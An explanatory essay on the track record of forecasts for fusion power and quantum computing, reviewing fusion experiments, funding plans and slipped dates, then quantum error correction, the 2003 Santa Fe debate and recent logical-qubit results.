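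ZETA was a large ring-shaped machine at Harwell in which an electric current heated deuterium gas and squeezed it away from the walls. In 1957 its detectors picked up bursts of up to a few million neutrons, the number physicists expected from fusion at about 5 million degrees. When Harwell published the results in January 1958, its director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from thermonuclear reactions.

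The neutrons were real, but Cockcroft's explanation was wrong. In a hot plasma, nuclei collide from all directions, so the neutrons should leave with the same average energy in every direction. The Harwell physicist Basil Rose found that they had more energy in one direction along the current than in the other. Instabilities in the plasma had created strong electric fields, which accelerated a few nuclei into the rest. This was also fusion, but a bigger machine would not have made it a power source, because nearly all the accelerated nuclei lose their energy without fusing, as they did in Cockcroft and Walton's lithium experiments. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

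Even if the neutrons had been thermonuclear, each burst would have released only a few millionths of a joule of fusion energy, from a machine that stored hundreds of thousands of joules for each pulse. Fusion caused by heat would have been an important result for plasma physics but very weak evidence about when a power station would open.

By 1980 forecasters could draw on much better physics. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act described two machines and gave a date for each. Congress did not then provide the money the plan required, so the Act is best treated as a forecast that was conditional on funding it did not get.

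Lockheed Martin offered less evidence for its 2014 forecast. The company said that in under a year it could build and test a reactor small enough to fit on a truck, and that it could have a prototype in five years and reactors in service in ten. It had published almost no measurements of the plasma, so outside physicists could hardly have known how far the design was from Lawson's conditions. That was a reason to give the dates little weight at the time.

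### What the experiments achieved

Progress towards breakeven was nonetheless very fast for about three decades. Most of it came from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine plasma with magnetic fields and a current through the plasma itself. Soviet physicists reported surprisingly good results from a tokamak called T-3 in 1968, and a British team confirmed the temperature the next year. By the mid-1990s the best triple product in a tokamak had risen roughly ten-thousandfold, to around 10²¹, doubling about every two years.

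A forecaster extending that trend from 1996 would have expected a tokamak to reach ignition before 2000, since 3 × 10²¹ was less than two doublings away. No tokamak has ignited yet. The trend had depended on a series of larger and more powerful machines, and the governments planning the next one, ITER, did not agree to build it until 2006.

The triple product was also becoming a less reliable guide to gain. According to Wurzel and Hsu, the American machine TFTR holds the tokamak record for triple product because its ions exceeded 40 keV in 1996, above the ideal range of about 10 to 30 keV for deuterium–tritium fuel. But the Joint European Torus (JET) in England achieved the highest gain in a tokamak in 1997, when it released about two-thirds as much fusion energy as it received in heating.

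In JET's later campaigns, physicists were practising long pulses for ITER, not trying to break the record for gain. JET released 59 megajoules in one pulse in 2021 and 69 in 2023, each a record at the time for the total energy from a magnetic fusion experiment. The gains were only 0.33 and 0.37. Headlines about record energy were accurate, but a reader could easily have taken them to mean that JET was getting closer to breakeven.

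Laser fusion took the opposite course, with years of disappointing results before a sudden improvement. The National Ignition Facility fires 192 lasers into a metal can the size of a pencil eraser. The inside of the can gives off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a small fuel capsule and drive the rest of it inwards. Computer simulations had suggested that this would ignite the fuel by 2012. When the National Ignition Campaign ended in September 2012, its best shots had released only a few thousand joules, less than 1% of the laser energy. The implosions were lopsided, and material from the capsule had mixed into the fuel and cooled it.

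The researchers spent the next nine years changing the capsules and the laser pulses. In February 2021 a shot released 0.17 megajoules, and six months later another released 1.37, eight times as much. Small improvements have large effects near ignition because extra fusion heats the fuel, which causes more fusion. A forecaster who judged progress by energy released would have seen almost no progress for years, even though temperatures and pressures were improving.

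On 5 December 2022 the facility produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a Q of about 1.5. Kritcher, who helped to design the experiment, concluded that nothing fundamental prevents a gain above 1 in the laboratory, but wrote that there was a "long way to go". The campaign had set the goal in 2006 for 2012, so it was met ten years late.

The same shot was far below breakeven for a power plant. TechSpot reports that the lasers consumed about 422 megajoules of electricity, so the fusion energy was about 0.7% of the electricity used. Turning the heat into electricity at 40% efficiency would have recovered only 0.3%. Much of the loss came from the lasers, which use 1990s technology, and newer ones can be far more efficient. With the 10%-efficient laser from the earlier example, a Q of 1.5 would still have returned only a tenth of the electricity.

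On 7 April 2025 the facility set a new record, releasing 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to the annual report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. An earlier test of the same target design had released 5 megajoules, a gain of 2.4. The laboratory attributes the increase to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. Laboratory officials still gave 8.6 megajoules as the record in March 2026.

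That is about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, enough to run an electric kettle for an hour. A laser power plant would have to repeat such a shot several times a second, with targets cheap enough to destroy each time. Livermore's results also vary widely. A shot in June 2025 released 2.4 megajoules and one in October released 3.6, though both had other purposes. The laboratory has lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbishes the equipment, as a precaution against debris that damages the optics.

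In April 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency approved a plan for an upgrade that would raise the maximum laser energy to 2.6 megajoules. The laboratory says this would make yields above 30 megajoules possible, which would mean a gain of more than 11. The upgrade, like the facility itself, is intended for weapons research, so its schedule is weak evidence of when laser power plants might arrive.

### SPARC

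The next machine likely to pass scientific breakeven is SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. In August 2026 the company's Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would begin operating "in coming months". Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* reports that the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, had put construction at about 80% complete and expected it to finish in early to mid 2027. The company also has a 2027 target for first plasma, which only shows that the machine works at low power. Attempts to reach a Q above 1 will come later. The original date of 2025 has therefore slipped by at least two years.

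The case that SPARC will work depends on its magnets. A tokamak with a stronger magnetic field can hold plasma at a higher pressure, so a smaller machine can achieve the same performance. SPARC's magnets use superconductors that keep working in stronger fields than older superconductors can, and the company plans to run them at up to 12.2 tesla. It tested a large prototype in 2021 and a second type of magnet in 2024, and has since tested 13 of the production magnets that surround the plasma. Its chief science officer says that outside plasma physicists had doubted only whether the company could build the magnets.

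The company has designed SPARC for a Q above 10, though Wurzel and Hsu list its stated mission as a more cautious Q of 2. By the formula above, SPARC would still roughly break even, with a Q of 1, if its triple product fell short of the design by a factor of about four. Frisch and Peierls had a similar margin, but decades of measurements on other tokamaks support the SPARC calculation. A forecaster can reasonably have high confidence that SPARC will break even if it runs as designed, and less confidence that it will do so in 2027, because a magnet fault or a leak could delay it by months even if the physics is sound.

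SPARC will not generate electricity. It could reach 140 megawatts of fusion power, but only in 10-second bursts, according to IET's *First component installed in commercial fusion plant ahead of 2027 energy generation*. Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026) reports that the company wants to follow it with ARC, a plant in Virginia that would supply 400 megawatts of electricity from the early 2030s. In June 2026 the company published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. These are a feasibility argument, on rung 2 of the ladder, and SPARC's results will test part of it. Much of ARC's schedule would remain uncertain even if SPARC succeeds, because SPARC will not test whether a plant can breed its own tritium or run for months.

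### Helion's 2028 promise

Helion, a company in Washington State, has made the boldest promise still outstanding. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028 from a 50-megawatt plant called Orion. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, traced how the promise has changed. In December 2025 Helion still predicted on its website that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining them. A Helion director told a conference in the summer of 2026 that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion now aims to reach full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

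The Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must supply any electricity by then. Helion might therefore meet the contract without supplying the electricity that most people thought it had promised by that date.

Helion's goal for Polaris, the prototype that comes before Orion, has changed in a similar way. In 2021 Helion said that Polaris could demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which requires some fusion energy to become electricity, even if the machine uses far more. Helion says it made the change because the industry had not defined "net electricity" well. Some fusion terms are poorly defined, but this one has a plain meaning, and Helion could have clarified it without switching to an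 easier goal.

Helion's design generates electricity without steam turbines. The machine compresses plasma with magnets, and when the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils. Wurzel and Hsu note that recovering the energy used for heating reduces the gain a plant needs. If Helion recovered 95% of the electricity it put into each pulse, fusion would have to supply only the missing 5% to break even. At 85%, it would have to supply 15%, or three times as much. The argument is sound in principle, but it depends heavily on a recovery efficiency that outsiders have not been able to check.

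In two papers published in 2026, plasma physicists questioned the physics behind Helion's approach. Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and he told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude". Helion also assumes that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons, which would reduce the energy lost as X-rays. Karl Lackner concluded that this probably would not hold in a power plant. Helion replies that its machine recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest and can do so before the nuclei cool.

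Nicolas describes himself as pessimistic about every fusion company, so his judgement should be discounted somewhat. But Helion shares much less of its research than competitors such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and the obvious way for it to answer both papers is to publish detailed measurements from Polaris. Until it does, a forecaster has good reason to doubt the 2030 date as well as the 2028 one. Helion has obtained two state licences for Orion, covering radioactive materials and air emissions, and World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports Helion's claim to be the first company with all the approvals needed to build and operate a fusion plant. The licences are evidence about safety and staffing but not about whether the plant will produce power.

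### ITER and the outside view of the dates

ITER's engineers designed it to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it receives. In 2006, its members signed the agreement to build it and planned to switch it on in 2016. The date moved to 2019 in the 2010 schedule, to 2025 in the 2016 schedule, and to 2034 in the schedule announced in 2024, which left the start ten years away, as it had been in 2006.

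This comparison exaggerates the most recent delay. The earlier schedules included a brief, low-power test soon after assembly, followed by years of further construction. The 2024 schedule drops that test and begins with a more complete machine. The start of operation therefore slipped by nine years, but deuterium-tritium operation slipped by only four, from 2035 to 2039. The deuterium-tritium date matters more because ITER needs tritium to reach its target gain. Like SPARC, ITER will not generate electricity.

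ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time, which would be useless to an electricity grid. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and thinks a commercial reactor is more likely around mid-century. TechSpot reports both views. Experts remain divided about how soon fusion could become commercial, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026).

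Cowley expects a pilot plant only a few years later than his laboratory's target, but a commercial plant about 15 years later than most of the private companies in the 2025 survey did. Companies need investors, and a date in the 2050s would not attract many. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Cowley does not need to attract investors, so his forecast is probably the better starting point for a commercial date, although his laboratory depends on public money for fusion research.

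## Were the fusion forecasts wrong?

Fusion power is always 30 years away, according to an old joke that the missed dates above seem to support. In the 1970s, physicists joked that a reactor was always 20 years away, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the US think tank IFP. Taken literally, the joke means that the expected date slips by a year every year. Many fusion researchers reply that their dates depended on funding that governments never provided. Past forecasts and budgets can help test both claims.

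### Forty years of "years away"

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected statements about the wait for fusion from 45 publications published between 1985 and 2022. They searched academic databases for terms such as "fusion energy" with phrases such as "years away", and followed up references. They separated statements about a demonstration plant, which would send the first fusion power to the grid, from statements about a first commercial plant, and fitted a curve to each group. The table shows the demonstration curve at ten-year intervals, with the date each wait implies.

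| Year | Expected wait (years) | Implied date | Change in the date over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 19 years later |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 9.5 years later |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | None |

The joke fits only the middle decade. Between 1992 and 2002 the date receded almost twice as fast as the joke implies, and between 2012 and 2022 it did not recede at all. The first date passed without a plant, and the other three are still in the future. The agreement between the last two shows that expectations have become steadier, but not that 2040 is right. (Nor does a constant wait prove that forecasters are foolish, since a technology with a constant hazard rate has the same expected wait every year until it arrives.)

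Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which suggest that the expected wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 for a commercial plant. If the expected dates had stayed fixed, the waits would have shrunk by ten years per decade. On these figures, the dates therefore slipped by 7.5 and 5.7 years per decade, although Takeda and colleagues present the shorter waits as progress.

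Neither straight-line trend is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% for commercial ones. The curves fit better, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004, which is reasonable evidence that the expected wait lengthened until the early 2000s and then shortened. One sentence in the article swaps the two straight-line slopes, but a new fit to the listed data confirms that 2.5 is the slope for demonstration plants.

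The 1992 figure is the weakest because only one statement about a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was 10 or 20 years away. Without that remark, the straight line falls by almost six years per decade instead of 2.5. The missed date of 2011 is therefore very weak evidence of what fusion scientists in general believed in 1992.

Many of the statements are not really forecasts. Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who quoted an old figure probably agreed with it, so 11 of their 26 entries for commercial plants are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. One of these, counted as a forecast of 50 years, comes from a book that set out to "dispel the notion" that fusion is always 50 years away. The number in the jokes was mostly 50 until 2011, then 40, and 30 from 2018, so part of the apparent progress comes from that change.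 The expected wait still rises and then falls when the jokes are excluded.

Other entries were originally lower limits. An author who wrote in 2000 that fusion power was "at least 25 years away" was right, but the entry is just "25 years". Another entry gives 15 years for a demonstration plant, but it is based on a date for the first self-sustaining reaction, which would not supply power to the grid.

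In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to Physics Today, Turchi (2022) described a gloomier pattern from 60 years in the field. When the research programmes were 10 years old, a reactor was expected in 10 years. When they were 20 years old it was expected in 20, and when they were 30 it was expected in 30. If that continued, the expected date would get two years later every year. His rule fits the commercial curve at its peak in 2001, when the US programme was 50 years old and the expected wait was 53 years. For 2022 it would give a wait of about 70 years, but the two commercial forecasts from that year in the collection average 23. Turchi thought a commercial reactor could be more than 50 years away.

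Turchi relied on his memory of briefings and did not count them, so the pattern he describes is weaker evidence than a list of dated statements. He also points out that people told the same 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Engineers could improve electric thrusters through frequent, quick tests, but fusion experiments are often too large and expensive for that.

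### The 1976 plan

One of the entries that Takeda and colleagues list as a 20-year forecast from 2005 comes from an article by Stephen Dean, a former manager of the US fusion programme. According to the conference version, Dean (2004), *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, 2025 was a target that a government panel recommended in 1990, not Dean's own forecast. The panel assumed that the annual budget would roughly double by 1996, but the budget fell, and Dean wrote that the US government no longer had any timetable for fusion.

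Dean had also chaired the committee behind the most important conditional forecast in the field, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan describes five possible programmes, called Logics, and gives a date for a demonstration reactor under each.

| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
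|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at a steady level | Possibly never | Not given |
| II | Moderate expansion | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | 20.1 |

Logics II to IV cost nearly the same in total, because a slower programme has to fund its staff and laboratories for longer. Their annual budgets differ much more, peaking at $855 million for Logic II and about $1.3 billion for Logic IV.

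The forecast depended on technical results as well as funding, but people who quote only the budget curves leave out the technical results. Under Logic III, the planners expected a reactor in 1995 if the physics and engineering went well, 1998 in the reference case, and 2005 if results were disappointing. That is a ten-year range for one budget, compared with 15 years between Logic V and Logic II.

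Rowberg (2000) recounts in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* that the administration chose a slower, cheaper programme in 1976 and told Congress to expect a demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2010. A congressional committee found the delay unacceptable and authorised extra money. But Congress never provided the money to meet the 1980 Act's target of 2000, and by 1984 the Department of Energy was saying practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away.

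The table compares two of the Logics with the budgets in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, converted to 1978 dollars using that document's price index.

| Year | Logic II ($ millions) | Logic III ($ millions) | Actual magnetic fusion budget ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1980 | 329 | 528 | 297 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 279 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| Total, 1978–90 | 5,760 | 8,950 | 3,510 |

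For the first three years, fusion received about as much as Logic II required. Over the whole period it received 61% of the Logic II total and 39% of the Logic III total. The United States built none of the machines that were supposed to lead from its first large tokamak to a demonstration reactor. Dean blamed "a weak-willed government" for refusing to pay for the programme's practical goal. He had a stake in that explanation because he had chaired the planning committee, but the budget figures support his main point that nobody carried out the plan. The absence of a reactor in 1998 therefore does not show that the plan was wrong.

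*A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, March 1990) gave a new forecast of a demonstration plant in about 2020 if the annual budget rose to $600 million, in 1990 dollars, by the mid-1990s. Dean was one of the plan's eight signatories. In the same dollars, the budget was about $305 million in 1995 and $204 million in 1996.

This second plan also allows a rough check of the claim that fusion was always a certain number of dollars away, rather than years. Baldwin and colleagues put the 1976 estimate at $36 billion in 1990 dollars, of which $3 billion had already been spent. The country spent another $8 billion by 1990, so $25 billion should have remained, but Baldwin and colleagues' new estimate was $18 billion. The estimated remaining cost had therefore fallen even faster than expected, partly because they now counted on other countries to share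 the cost of ITER. The comparison is also between two estimates, and such estimates can rise. ITER was estimated to cost $4.9 billion in 1989, and IFP reports that the official cost of a smaller version has since reached $22 billion, only partly because of inflation.

### Projects that got their money

If money had been the only problem, the projects that received it should have met their goals. Several did not.

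Spitzer's first plan for the stellarator, in the early 1950s, had three stages. Model A, a small machine, would show whether a magnetic field could hold a plasma, Model B would be larger, and Model C would reach 100 million degrees and amount to a prototype power reactor. Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have Model C running within a decade. IFP reports that US funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958. Model C did run, but it reached only about 1 million degrees and held its heat for about a thousandth of a second. Spitzer's theory treated the plasma as a collection of independent particles, but a real plasma churns and leaks, and spending more money on a larger machine would not have corrected that error.

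In the 1970s governments paid for three much larger machines: TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60. TFTR and JET were designed to reach breakeven, and JT-60 to reach the equivalent conditions without tritium. JT-60 did so after a rebuild, according to a calculation of what it would have achieved with tritium. By the same kind of calculation, JET also passed breakeven in 1992, at 1.14, but it later reached only two-thirds with real tritium. Dean describes all three as having approximately reached scientific breakeven. That description is generous to TFTR, which reached about 0.3.

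These results count against his claim that the United States would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if it had built its next tokamak. The machine was a reasonable next step, but its designers would have been extrapolating from experiments that had fallen short.

The National Ignition Facility is an even clearer case, because its money came from the nuclear weapons programme. The US laser fusion budget rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999. According to IFP, the facility was due to be finished in 2002 for $2.1 billion, but was finished in 2009 for $4 billion. It achieved ignition 13 years later.

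This evidence makes Logic III's date of 1998 look optimistic, and its pessimistic date of 2005 would have been a better starting point even with full funding. A fully funded 1976 plan might still have succeeded, because it allowed for disappointing results and a programme with more machines could have recovered from some of them.

The lack of a fusion reactor today is weak evidence about whether money or physics was the main obstacle. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an underfunded programme would have had a 98% chance of producing no reactor by now if the main obstacle was money, and a 100% chance if the physics was too hard. The outcome is almost equally likely either way, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change her opinion. The funded projects are much better evidence, because their expected results depend more on which obstacle was the main one.

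Funding and progress also affected each other. Oil prices fell by almost 70% in real terms between 1981 and 1986, which made new energy sources less urgent whatever happened in the laboratory. Rowberg thinks Congress also changed course once it realised that a commercial plant was at least several decades away, so slow progress helped to cause the cuts that researchers later blamed for it.

### How to score a conditional forecast

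A fair scorer should first choose the milestone, preferably from a document written before the result. Whether TFTR succeeded, for example, depends on which milestone is used. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration set it the goals of a temperature of 5 to 10 keV and a density multiplied by confinement time of at least 10¹³ seconds per cubic centimetre. TFTR eventually met both, but it did not demonstrate breakeven, as Congress had expected it to.

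The next step is to check whether the forecast's condition was met. If it wasn't, the forecaster deserves neither blame nor credit. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts, each giving a different project a 70% chance of success if it is funded. Four of the projects are funded, and two of those succeed. The right score is two out of four, against an expected 2.8. A critic who ignored the condition would report two out of ten, and a defender who blamed the budget for every failure would report two out of two.

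The conditions attached to a forecast are often only partly met. The best remedy is to give dates for several levels of funding, as the 1976 planners did. A vague condition such as "adequate funding" is worse, because the forecaster can always say afterwards that the funding was inadequate. Actual spending kept up with Logic II only until about 1980, and IFP notes that it later fell below even Logic I. The Logic I forecast, that a practical system might never be built, therefore best matches what happened. It has held up so far, although a claim that something "might never" happen is hard to disprove.

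Finally, the scorer should separate three kinds of error. In a physics error, nature behaves differently from what was calculated. In an engineering error, the machine takes longer or costs more to build than its designers expected. In a budget error, someone expects funding that never arrives. The table applies these rules to forecasts from the American programme.

| Forecast | Condition | Did the condition hold? | Score |
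|---|---|---|---|
| 1971: scientific feasibility possible by 1980 | "Adequate funding" | Largely, since the budget rose almost sixfold in real terms from 1972 to 1980 | Wrong, if it meant breakeven |
| 1976: TFTR running by mid-1981 | Money for construction | Yes | About 18 months late, an engineering error |
| 1976: demonstration reactor in 1998 | Logic III budgets | No | Void |
| 1990: demonstration plant in 2020 | $600 million a year by the mid-1990s | No | Void |
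| 1990s: National Ignition Facility complete in 2002 | Money for construction | Yes, and it eventually received more than planned | Seven years late, an engineering error |
| 2006: ignition by September 2012 | A working laser and money for experiments | Yes | Ten years late, mainly a physics error |

A void forecast can still be wrong about the budget if its author expected the money to come. Anyone who told the public in 1980 to expect a plant in 2000, without mentioning the appropriations it needed, made an unconditional forecast that was wrong. The planners who wrote "1998 under Logic III" did not make an unconditional forecast, because they had said that others would decide the budget.

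## What was forecast for quantum computing, and what happened?

Physicists' doubts about quantum computing were more basic than their doubts about fusion. In the mid-1990s, several leading physicists argued that a large quantum computer would never work, whereas nobody denied that nuclei could fuse. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a computer could factor very large numbers quickly and so break RSA, the encryption that protects much of the internet's traffic. Rolf Landauer, William Unruh, and Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond argued that decoherence would ruin any useful calculation. Dyakonov (2014) recalls in *Prospects for Quantum Computing* that Landauer wanted every proposal for a quantum computer to carry a disclaimer that it "probably will not work".

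If each operation has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without error 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 operations does so only 0.0045% of the time. Breaking a full-sized RSA key takes billions of operations, so better hardware alone was never likely to be enough.

### Error correction and the threshold theorem

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. This method does not carry over directly to qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds. A qubit can also drift by any small amount instead of flipping completely.

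In 1995 and 1996 Shor and the British physicist Andrew Steane found ways around all of these problems. Their codes spread one logical qubit over several physical qubits without copying it. The machine measures only comparisons, such as whether two neighbouring qubits agree, and the pattern of disagreements shows where the error is without revealing the stored value. Each comparison also forces a qubit that has drifted slightly either back to its proper state or into a complete, recognisable error, so the machine has only a few kinds of error to fix.

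The extra qubits and measurements can fail too. The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the late 1990s, shows that correction can still come out ahead. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) give the usual scaling rule in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*:

logical error rate ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code distance, a measure of the code's size. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, one of distance 5 any two, and one of distance 7 any three. Each step up multiplies the logical error rate by p/p_th, so the rate falls tenfold per step if p is a tenth of the threshold and about doubles if p is twice the threshold.

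The table uses the surface code formula from Sevilla and Riedel (2020), *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*. The surface code is a popular design with a threshold of about 1%.

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical error rate if p = 0.5% | Logical error rate if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 8 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 11 | 441 | 5 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million |
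| 25 | 2,401 | 4 in a million | 3 in 10¹⁵ |

Both columns are below the threshold, but only the last reaches the error rates that code-breaking needs with a few thousand physical qubits per logical qubit. A machine just under the threshold meets the theorem's condition but would need far too many physical qubits to be affordable.

Supporters of quantum computing had no natural example to point to, so they had to rely on this theorem. A forecaster who accepted it still had to ask whether anyone could make good enough qubits in large numbers, and whether the noise in a real machine would satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

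### The Santa Fe debate

On 4 June 2003, four scientists argued for quantum computing and four against it at a conference in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The transcript, *Dreams versus Reality*, by Doering, Caves and colleagues, opens with a disclaimer that the participants wanted a lively debate and did not necessarily hold the views they expressed. Their estimates are therefore weaker evidence of what physicists believed than a survey would be.

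Daniel Lidar argued that no law of nature prevents building a quantum computer and that there are very good reasons to build one, so there was "no question" that people would. He relied on the threshold theorem, and put the threshold at about one error in 10,000 operations (10⁻⁴). His argument was a good answer to the objection that decoherence made quantum computers impossible, but it did not include a date. When an audience member asked whether the rest was just engineering, Lidar replied that a proof of viability left plenty of basic research to do.

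David Ferry of Arizona State University wanted to see practical results from a laboratory, and complained that after more than two decades the field had two algorithms and no working machine. He recalled a famous expert on superconductivity saying that all the theory in the world had not raised the temperature at which materials superconduct by even a thousandth of a degree. Lidar answered that experimenters had entangled four qubits in the previous few years, and that he saw no reason for progress to stop.

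Carlton Caves, on Lidar's side, gave separate estimates for three machines:

| Machine | Caves's estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary but scalable, able to factor 15 | 10–15 years | 2013–18 |
| Useful quantum simulator | 20–30 years | 2023–33 |
| General-purpose quantum computer | 50 years | 2053 |

He also told the audience how to interpret such estimates. He said that physicists who say ten years have some idea how to proceed but hope the funders will forget the date, while those who say more than 30 have no idea and somebody has forced them to guess.

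Julio Gea-Banacloche, on the other side, said he was more optimistic than Caves. He thought a simulator with about 100 qubits was possible in 10 or 15 years. But he did not expect anyone ever to see a million-qubit machine for breaking codes, mainly because he doubted there would be demand for one. He thought it would take at least 20 or 30 years, and by then people would have switched to encryption it could not break. He expected quantum code-breaking to lose out to an alternative before it arrived, as the ISDN network in the Japanese surveys did.

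Caves said a 10,000-qubit computer was a much harder goal than the Moon landing had been in 1960, because the Moon landing was basically engineering. He doubted that even a budget like the Manhattan Project's would bring a quantum computer much sooner, since nobody yet knew which kind of qubit to build. The fusion planners of 1976, by contrast, had offered an earlier date for each larger budget.

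### What the experiments have shown

Sevilla and Riedel wrote in 2020 that no machine had yet created a logical qubit. Google passed the error-correction threshold in 2024. Its researchers stored a logical qubit in surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, and each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1. The largest code used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of about 0.14% per round of checks. It kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

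In October 2026 Lavasani and colleagues reported a factor of about 12 on Helios, a machine built by Quantinuum that uses electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. Helios has 98 qubits, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). Each run in the table lasted 20 rounds of checks.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical error rate per round |
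|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The difference between a factor of 2.1 and a factor of 12 greatly affects how large a code must be. Suppose a long calculation can tolerate an error rate of about 2 in a trillion per round. If both trends continue, the Helios code would reach that rate at distance 19, with 541 physical qubits per logical qubit. Google's 2024 code would need distance 61 and about 7,400 physical qubits per logical qubit.

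That extrapolation is long, and the last row of the table depends on only three failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 in a million. The experiment also mostly tested storage. Lavasani and colleagues did run some logical operations, and going from distance 3 to distance 5 cut the error rate from 7 in 10,000 to 7 in 100,000. But these operations were Clifford gates, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently, and Helios has too few qubits to run the same test at distance 7. A program worked out the corrections after the experiment ended, whereas a full-scale machine will have to work them out while it runs.

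Machines that use trapped atoms are also slow. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) gives a millisecond as a typical time for one round of checks with trapped ions, while designs for superconducting machines commonly assume a microsecond. A calculation that takes a day at the faster speed would take nearly three years at the slower one.

Companies often advertise their number of logical qubits, but these numbers are hard to compare. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms with a code of distance 2, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. Such a code can detect an error but not correct it, so runs with a detected error are usually discarded. This is fine for short calculations, but if 1% of steps had a detected error, only about one run in 23,000 would reach 1,000 steps.

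Larger demonstrations have come from IBM and Quantinuum. In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on logical circuits beyond the leading methods of simulation on ordinary computers. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it used 70 logical qubits and 2,415 logical two-qubit operations, with logical error rates about a tenth of the physical ones. The researchers chose the task because it was hard for ordinary computers, not because anybody needed the answer. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran better-known algorithms on up to 12 logical qubits but did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, meaning protected against errors at every step.

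### How theory moved the target

While experimenters lowered the error rates, theorists raised the rate that a machine could tolerate. At Santa Fe, Laszlo Kish complained that error correction needed an error rate of 10⁻⁶, which seemed hopeless. Caves replied that the figure was more like 10⁻⁴ (0.01%), and that some schemes might raise it to 1%, "and then you're in the ballgame". The surface code's threshold turned out to be about 1%. A machine with a physical error rate of 0.1% is therefore ten times better than the surface code requires, though it would have been ten times too noisy by Lidar's figure. A forecaster who compared 2003 hardware with the 2003 threshold would have overestimated the necessary improvement a hundredfold.

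Something similar happened to the estimated size of a machine that could break RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys. These estimates are feasibility arguments, since nobody has built such a machine.

| Date | Design | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå, surface code | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Gidney, surface code | Under 1 million | About 5 days |
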